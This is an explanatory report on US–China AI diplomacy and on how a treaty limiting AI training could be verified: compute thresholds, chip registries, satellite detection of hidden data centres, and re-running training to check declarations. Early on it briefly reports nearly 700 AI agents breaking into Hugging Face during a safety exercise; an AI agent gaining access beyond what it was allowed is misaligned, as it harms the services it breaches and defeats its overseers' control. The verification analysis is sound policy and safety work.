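The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. The Trump administration applies the term to AI in general, while researchers usually reserve it for AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Diplomats can hold a dialogue without agreeing on a definition, but a ban on "super intelligence" would cover far more systems under the administration's definition than under the researchers' definition.

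The term "incident" is just as vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Experts gave the American broadcaster VOA different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

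The same event can meet one of these definitions but not another. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what VOA describes as a safety exercise. Triolo's definition would cover this attack, but Chan's might not, because it didn't shut down anything comparable to a hospital.

Triolo pointed out that both governments would need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without such rules, a government that didn't notify the other of an incident could truthfully say it hadn't known about it.

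The November understanding is vaguer still. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The best public source is a television interview that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the day after the meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

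If a ship's defences fired automatically at an incoming missile, that would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not a rule that covered only the launch of major operations. Bessent also did not explain how much involvement is enough. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved, though he may have done little more than press a button. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

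China gives yet another account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. That could cover far more than military decisions, or be a general aspiration that binds nobody.

Officials have made little visible progress since then. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first session of the dialogue and would hold the next before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It is unclear whether that next session took place. The two militaries had also promised to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation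 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited a November report that they were still working on it and that American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The ozone treaties also began with a vague convention, but its parties at least agreed on which gases worried them.

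### A draft with numbers in it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, have written a much more exact agreement. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and they want to stop its development until somebody knows how to make it safe. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

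| What the rule covers | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | None |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Group of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a monitored facility |
| Research | Advances towards superintelligence, or undermines verification | Restricted or banned |

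People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some useful advances, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

Most training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are harmless, and companies carry them out for ordinary commercial reasons. A treaty that banned all of them would spare inspectors from judging intentions, as the limit on uranium enrichment did in the Iran nuclear deal.

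Even a numerical limit needs counting rules, just as New START needed one for bombers. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, then trains it further with another 6 × 10²³. Both runs are legal with approval if the treaty counts them separately, but the company has broken the ban if the treaty adds them together. The parties would also have to decide whether to count failed experiments, or the computation an older model used to write training material for the new one.

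### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on clusters is meant to support the limit on training. Developers use thousands of chips for the most advanced models, but even the sixteen chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few people outside the industry would own a cluster that the rule covers.

The draft puts the combined top speed of sixteen H100s at 15,840 TFLOP/s, or 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that speed, the cluster needs about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about a week to reach 10²². Real clusters run well below their top speed. At 40% of it, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years, and reaching 10²² would take about 18 days.

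A cluster just under the limit is therefore a poor way to break the ban, because few developers would wait five years for a model that others could already surpass. But at 40% of its top speed, the same cluster could perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, twenty times the threshold above which a run needs approval. It could pass that threshold in less than three weeks, with no inspector watching.

Tightening the cluster limit to close this gap wouldn't be practical. A single H100 at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the coalition would have to monitor every such chip in the world. For small clusters, the approval rule would depend mostly on the owners' honesty. It would be exact but hard to check, like the limit on how much oil a tanker could discharge over a voyage.

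The draft also states the cluster limit as 253,440 TFLOP-bit/s, which is the speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number (here 16), because chips run at different speeds in different number formats. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so it gets roughly the same score in both formats. A simple total of FLOP would count every operation equally, so sixteen H100s at top speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about one year if a developer trained in 8-bit numbers, compared with about two years in 16-bit numbers.

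### The redraft of April 2026

The original draft defined a cluster by its speed and its connections. Chips belonged to the same cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between machines carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they were networked to work on something together. The draft used 25 gigabits because that is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

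Within months, another researcher at the institute found that the definition left room for a developer to spread a banned run across many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit on memory. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount that sixteen H100s have, would fall under the rules even if its speed were below the limit.

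The original wording already banned the practice, since it covered any chips networked to work together. But an owner could deny that the chips had ever worked together, and an inspector who found one small group might not be able to prove otherwise. The new limit resembles the equipment rules for tankers in that the amount of memory in a machine is much harder to dispute.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating in this way and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites, which would make the scheme easier to discover. These figures are rough because they come from a simulation that extends published experimental results to sizes nobody has tried.

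The memory limit also affects honest owners. Nvidia's H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Somebody could keep sixteen H200s without registering them under the first definition, but only nine under the second. If chips keep gaining memory faster than speed, the rule will become stricter every year without anyone deciding to tighten it.

### Why other proposals allow larger runs

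Other proposals for international limits set thresholds between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, ten to a thousand times as high as the threshold in MIRI's ban. Part of the reason is that a threshold can trigger requirements short of a ban, which a company can accept at a level where it would fight a ban. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties.

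The proposals also reflect different guesses about danger. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high could be disastrous, while setting it too low would only give up some benefits. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would weigh those two mistakes differently.

A lower limit would also ban more of what companies already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Their draft would ban training any more models on that scale, while a limit of 10²⁵ would still allow them and mainly restrict the larger developers.

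A lower limit, however, is harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, explains that more people can break an agreement as the computation needed for a violation falls. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs hundreds of thousands of H100s, which very few organisations have. Thousands of organisations could afford the few hundred chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP.

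### How the number ages

A company could obey a limit on computation, measured in FLOP, and still build much more capable models every year, because developers keep improving their algorithms and data. If these improvements make training three times as efficient each year, it will be 27 (3³) times as efficient after three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, it will be 216 (6³) times as efficient after three years, and the same run would match one that takes about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

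The cluster limit weakens over time in the same way. After three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would require 3.7 × 10²² FLOP at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster one. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish the first training run in 68 days and the second, which would be too small to need approval, in about eight and a half days.

The table shows how much time a lower limit gains. The figure of 10²⁸ FLOP for a dangerous model built with today's methods is only an illustration. The chips are assumed to run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and their cost is based on the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

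| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it | Cost of the chips | Years until a legal run could be dangerous, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $90 million | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $9 billion | 2.1 | 1.3 |

A limit ten times stricter would last about two years longer at the slower rate and 15 months longer at the faster one. If the dangerous level were 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁸, every limit would last that much less time, and a limit of 10²⁷ would be useless from the start.

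Both rates are very uncertain. Researchers infer them by comparing models from different years, which also differ in size, data and purpose. An improvement that helps a large run may do less for a small one, and the calculation for sixteen chips would then be too pessimistic. Progress under a treaty could also be slower than in the past, because developers find many improvements by running large experiments that the treaty would forbid. It could be faster if existing AI systems become good at AI research. The draft would let people keep using those systems for other things.

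This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They intend the restrictions to be narrow and point out that governments already limit research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But the research restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to write precisely. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train models with half the electricity. She may only want to reduce her company's bills, but if the method works by needing fewer operations, it also lets every legal training run produce a more capable model. A rule against research that "advances toward superintelligence" would have to be precise enough to determine whether she broke it. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty.

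The coalition could instead lower the limits as methods improve, and the draft allows it to change them after the agreement takes effect. An executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in these decisions so that the limits can be changed quickly, which would avoid the kind of delay that affected the 1969 limits on oil discharges. But if a change needs the consent of both countries, either could block it to keep an outdated limit that benefits its own companies.

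At the slower rate, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP within three years to hold capabilities steady. At the faster rate, the threshold would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹, less than half the level at which the draft starts monitoring. The cluster limit would have to shrink too, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to still be able to monitor known chips as the threshold falls, but they think the search for hidden chips will fail first.

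## Can a state find all of another state's AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control computing power wherever there is enough of it to commit a violation. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that a state has already hidden. The eight proposals they compare focus mainly on the first task and less on the other two, though a state could break the agreement at one large hidden site even if it followed the rules at every monitored one.

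### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could search for data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres, so inspectors would have to find small sites as well as large ones. New chips, by contrast, all come from a few factories.

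To make tracking possible, each state would first declare which chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips, record each one in a registry and install cameras to show whether any leave. New chips would enter the registry at the factory, and inspectors would follow them through testing, packaging (which joins a processor to its memory) and installation in a monitored data centre. The agreement would normally forbid moving chips anywhere else. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately, because they depend on access to buildings rather than new technology.

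Counting chips resembles accounting for uranium, but it should be easier because each chip is a separate object that inspectors can identify. They would still struggle to notice a few missing chips in a large stock. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors choose 300 registered chips at random and ask to see them, they have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If the country has moved only 16, their chance is about 0.5%, and they would have to check about 171,000 chips to raise it to 95%. Cameras would therefore be important, since one camera can watch many chips continuously.

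Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking doesn't fail at any particular cluster size, because inspectors follow every chip individually. They accept that losses in transport matter more when a violation needs fewer chips.

If every new chip enters the registry, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. A state couldn't replace its hidden chips as they wore out, but better algorithms could make them more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 1,000 hidden chips could do what takes 27,000 today. So inspectors couldn't safely ignore a small hidden stock just because it had stopped growing.

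### Few factories, and what Chinese production would change

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. So inspectors could watch most of the world's production by visiting a few sites. If tracking failed, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could stop production altogether.

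They also think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If a violation needed fewer or simpler chips, a secret factory would become more practical, but it would still be easier to find than a data centre just large enough to break the rules.

When a foreign company sells a chip to a Chinese customer, the seller has a record of it, but a chip made and used in China leaves no such record abroad. Even if everyone knew where the Chinese factories were, inspectors would need access to them to confirm how many chips they produced.

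Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips, and reports that half the chips work. It would register 300,000 chips a month. If 55% actually work, another 30,000 chips a month are missing from the registry. To detect this, inspectors would have to count the faulty chips as well as the good ones, or check the output against deliveries of memory. If the memory came from a foreign company, its sales records would provide a second count.

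Records of chipmaking equipment could also help. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. ASML should therefore know where many of the important machines are. Its records would become less useful if China learned to make its own machines.

China would have to open its factories, but the United States would have most of the chips to be checked. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If that is right and the United States hid 1% of its capacity, the hidden part would equal about 16% of China's total. China would therefore need very accurate figures from the United States.

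Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated long enough for that to be useful. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that monitors a chip's use, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Inspections could start sooner, but they require governments to accept foreign inspectors.

### Location checks in late 2026

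A server could also check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within four milliseconds, the signal spent at most two milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slower reply proves less, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

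The reply also proves little if someone has copied the key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A remote check may therefore work against a smuggler but not against a government.

Nvidia already sells chips that work with a system of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install on their servers, sends data about their chips to a service run by Nvidia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes how the company planned to estimate the chips' location from communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United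 States to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement and hasn't explained how it will verify locations for government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

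Congress may soon make such checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December, people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress hadn't yet passed.

The wording leaves the department a lot of freedom. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. "Periodic on-site audits" would satisfy the requirement without any remote tracking. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare for a visit. Eastland's sources said the final negotiations changed the bill very little.

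Neither the software nor the bill would work as well for a treaty as for export controls. The bill covers only chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't help China find chips inside the United States. Nvidia's software depends on an American company's servers, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned whether location features could give Washington a way into Chinese systems. Rival states would need a system they could both inspect, without either being able to control it secretly.

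Existing controls on chip sales haven't stopped smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American officials had no right to inspect Chinese data centres in those years, so fewer chips might go missing under a treaty that gave inspectors access. Still, the smuggling shows that sales records alone can't establish where a chip ends up.

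### What can outsiders see?

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to find the world's AI chips using public sources. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips it counted, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But it could trace only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, to specific facilities.

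That 15% is a poor guide to what a serious search could achieve, because Epoch looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other owners and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would draw about 1,000 megawatts (MW), so it would be extremely difficult to hide.

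Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a larger site needs larger and more distinctive machines to remove the heat.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
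| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an analyst who saw several towers beside a small building would have good reason to look more closely. Towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a site with a tenth as many chips would probably use the same kind of chillers as many other buildings.

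Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10 MW on a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish that small ones cannot be detected, because a program that could find 30% of them would still miss all four about a quarter of the time. However, the change in cooling equipment is a separate reason to expect worse results at small sizes.

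Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But a steady 10 MW load could also come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine, and a 0.1 MW site could blend in among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. Ansari adds that power use can't be used to distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often this method would raise false alarms.

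A state can observe another by satellite without its permission, but usually needs permission to get its electricity records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but they need access to the country's airspace, and the pictures show only the outside of a building. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be near a suspected site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. Inspectors would also need the right to enter, and states have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

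Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide its sites, the researchers can't rule out undetected ones of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study and that their estimates for concealment are very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other, or consider whether legal and political obstacles would stop inspectors before technical limits did.

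### From ten thousand chips to sixteen

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on how much computation the treaty allows. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s running at 40% of its top speed would take to reach each computation limit.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
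| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

If the treaty banned only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to break the ban, which would give inspectors a long time to find the site. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴, the same site could break the ban in three days. A site of 1,000 chips, which might look like a hotel from above, could break it in a month.

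MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters would be far harder to enforce, because it is only 16 chips, and Clymer's program seems to need a site more than 600 times that size. A cluster of 17 chips would break the limit but draw only about 17 kilowatts, so inspectors would have little chance of finding it with satellites or electricity records. They would have to rely almost entirely on the registry, and might never find chips that a state left out of its first declaration.

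Employees could report a hidden site, but a smaller site has fewer employees who might do so. If, for example, each employee has a 2% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 100 employees has about an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and a site with ten has about an 18% chance. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A treaty could offer similar rewards, though an employee who reported a secret state programme would take a much greater risk than someone who reported smuggling.

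Finished AI models may also provide evidence of the chips used to make them. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes a November 2026 analysis by the American researcher Will Depue, who claims that the numbers inside a published model can preserve traces of the type of chip that generated its starting values. He reports finding traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and says the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had already named it. Even if the method is reliable, it can't show where the chips were, and a company could have rented them in another country. It also requires a copy of the model, and a state that had trained one in secret would have little reason to publish it.

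## Can a training run be checked without exposing its secrets?

Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip was, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference by reading the operator's code, data and models, but no government would want to give a rival the chance to copy its companies' most valuable secrets or its own military ones.

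### Records, samples and re-runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a method that later proposals build on. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) occasionally saves a snapshot of these weights. The operator declares its training runs, and inspectors compare the declarations with the records of a random sample of chips. The inspectors then re-run short segments of the training on separate computers that both sides trust. If they start from one snapshot and use the declared code and data, they should arrive at roughly the next snapshot.

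The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. It can do this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a larger file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The operator gives the inspectors the hashes straight away but keeps the files. If the inspectors later ask about a file, the operator has to produce one that matches the hash, so it can't rewrite the record.

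Inspectors need to check only a few records. The calculation is the same as for warhead inspections under New START. If 1% of the records would reveal a breach, 299 independent checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those records, whatever the size of the data centre. If only 0.1% would, inspectors need 2,995 checks for the same 95% chance.

A treaty would limit the amount of computation, though, and a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. MIRI's proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 80 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform in a year. Those chips would be 0.04% of a fleet of 200,000, so inspectors would need about 7,500 checks. In a fleet of 2 million, they would need about 75,000. At 300 checks a day, inspectors could complete the 7,500 checks for the smaller fleet in 25 days, long before the run finished.

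All this assumes that a check exposes any false record it examines. But an operator might invent a training run, with code and data designed to pass the re-run, and use the chips for something else. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems. If inspectors could detect only one in ten of the forgeries they checked, they would need ten times as many checks, and if forgeries always passed, no number of checks would be enough.

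Re-runs can also make an honest operator look guilty. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A re-run that adds numbers in a different order may therefore give a slightly different answer. Inspectors could ignore small differences, but a cheater might then hide information in them.

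The hardest part is finding computers that both sides trust for the re-runs. The operator has to be sure the computers won't leak its secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure the results can't be faked. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They also describe a cruder method that doesn't require anyone to see the code. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the rest. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. This method would become less reliable as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

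### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could check that declared work is what the operator claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work, including on hidden chips. Inspectors could combine several layers in case one fails.

| Layer | What it could show | What it relies on | Did it exist in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model | The chip's designer, factory and secret keys | Yes, but probably not secure against a state |
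| Network taps | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | The taps and the computers that analyse the data | Some parts; the analysis was unsolved |
| Physical sensors and re-runs | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time and power | The sensors, their seals and the computers for re-runs | Some parts; the analysis was unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach an employee knows about | Employees who are willing and able to report | Ready to set up |
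| Interviews with staff | Breaches that staff reveal by accident | Staff who can't lie convincingly | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Any breach that spies or intercepted messages reveal | A state's own agencies | Already in use |

Security features in chips could give inspectors the most exact information. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, which could make the chip log its work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute used this method in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to run confidential safety tests.

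That pilot is weak evidence about a treaty, because Anthropic wasn't trying to break into its own chips, while a hostile state could keep a chip in a laboratory for months. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and they usually can't handle the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Manufacturers often can't repair flaws in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

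Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange. Sensors measure signs of activity such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If the declared work should have taken 80 days but the chips were busy for 100, the operator has to explain the other 20.

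Sensors are imprecise, however. Suppose they could account for all but 5% of the work of 100,000 H100s. The remaining 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors might accept this gap under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is 17 times MIRI's limit.

The other three layers rely on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential witnesses. Inspectors could meet employees regularly and show them, in confidence, what their employer had declared. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

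Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If each had a 50% chance of catching a breach and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 98%. If only the three that rely on people were ready, the chance would be about 88%. It would fall to 50% if those three succeeded or failed together, because a small, loyal team that could defeat one could defeat them all. The layers can also strengthen one another, because tampering with a chip or a sensor takes accomplices who might talk.

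### A design for existing data centres

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that inspectors could add to today's data centres within weeks or months. The paper, a working draft from MIRI, assumes that the operator and the inspector each work with a hostile government. The system has five steps:

1. A tap copies all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, calculates hashes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
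2. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy, to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
3. The inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. Three small clusters, trusted by the operator, the inspectors and a third party respectively, each re-run the work and check it against the rules.
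5. If all three agree, both sides receive a very short result. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

The design uses three clusters because Cankaya doesn't think rival states can build a complex chip that they both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts that an inspector could see. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's system, the only parts that both sides must trust are simple components such as optical splitters, in which strands of glass touch and divide a beam of light. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope.

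Each side could also run the heavy calculations on fast AI chips that it didn't fully trust. It would give the chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip couldn't copy it. A simpler, trusted device would then compare the chips' answer with the operator's.

The taps don't directly prevent secret work inside the servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind and says that it prevents an operator from getting the results out. An operator might still try to send them by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second by filtering or jamming them, but that stopping them completely would be much harder.

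Whether that is good enough depends on what the operator wants to smuggle out. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 50 years to send at 1,000 bits a second. An answer of 1,000 characters would take about eight seconds. The system could therefore stop an operator from removing a secretly trained model much more easily than it could stop someone inside from asking that model a question and sending out the answer. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

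Training is harder to monitor than everyday use. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users without the rest of the data centre, so inspectors can tap the connections around each group. A large training run may connect a whole data centre, so inspectors would have to put taps around all of it or tap the very fast links inside. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of what the site costs. Taps on the internal links would probably have to cover only some of them at first and rely on random samples.

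The parties also need to decide what to do about false alarms. A faulty cable or a stray cosmic ray could produce a wrong hash. If one check in a million failed this way, inspectors who made 10,000 checks a day would get a false alarm about every 100 days. If the parties treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheater could always blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors first and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves the procedure to others.

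### What tests have shown

By June 2026 nobody had built Cankaya's full system, though researchers had tested several of its parts. To deal with rounding, Cankaya had the operator record details such as the type of chip and how many requests it handled at once. A program then used these details to reproduce the original order of additions. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program was a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

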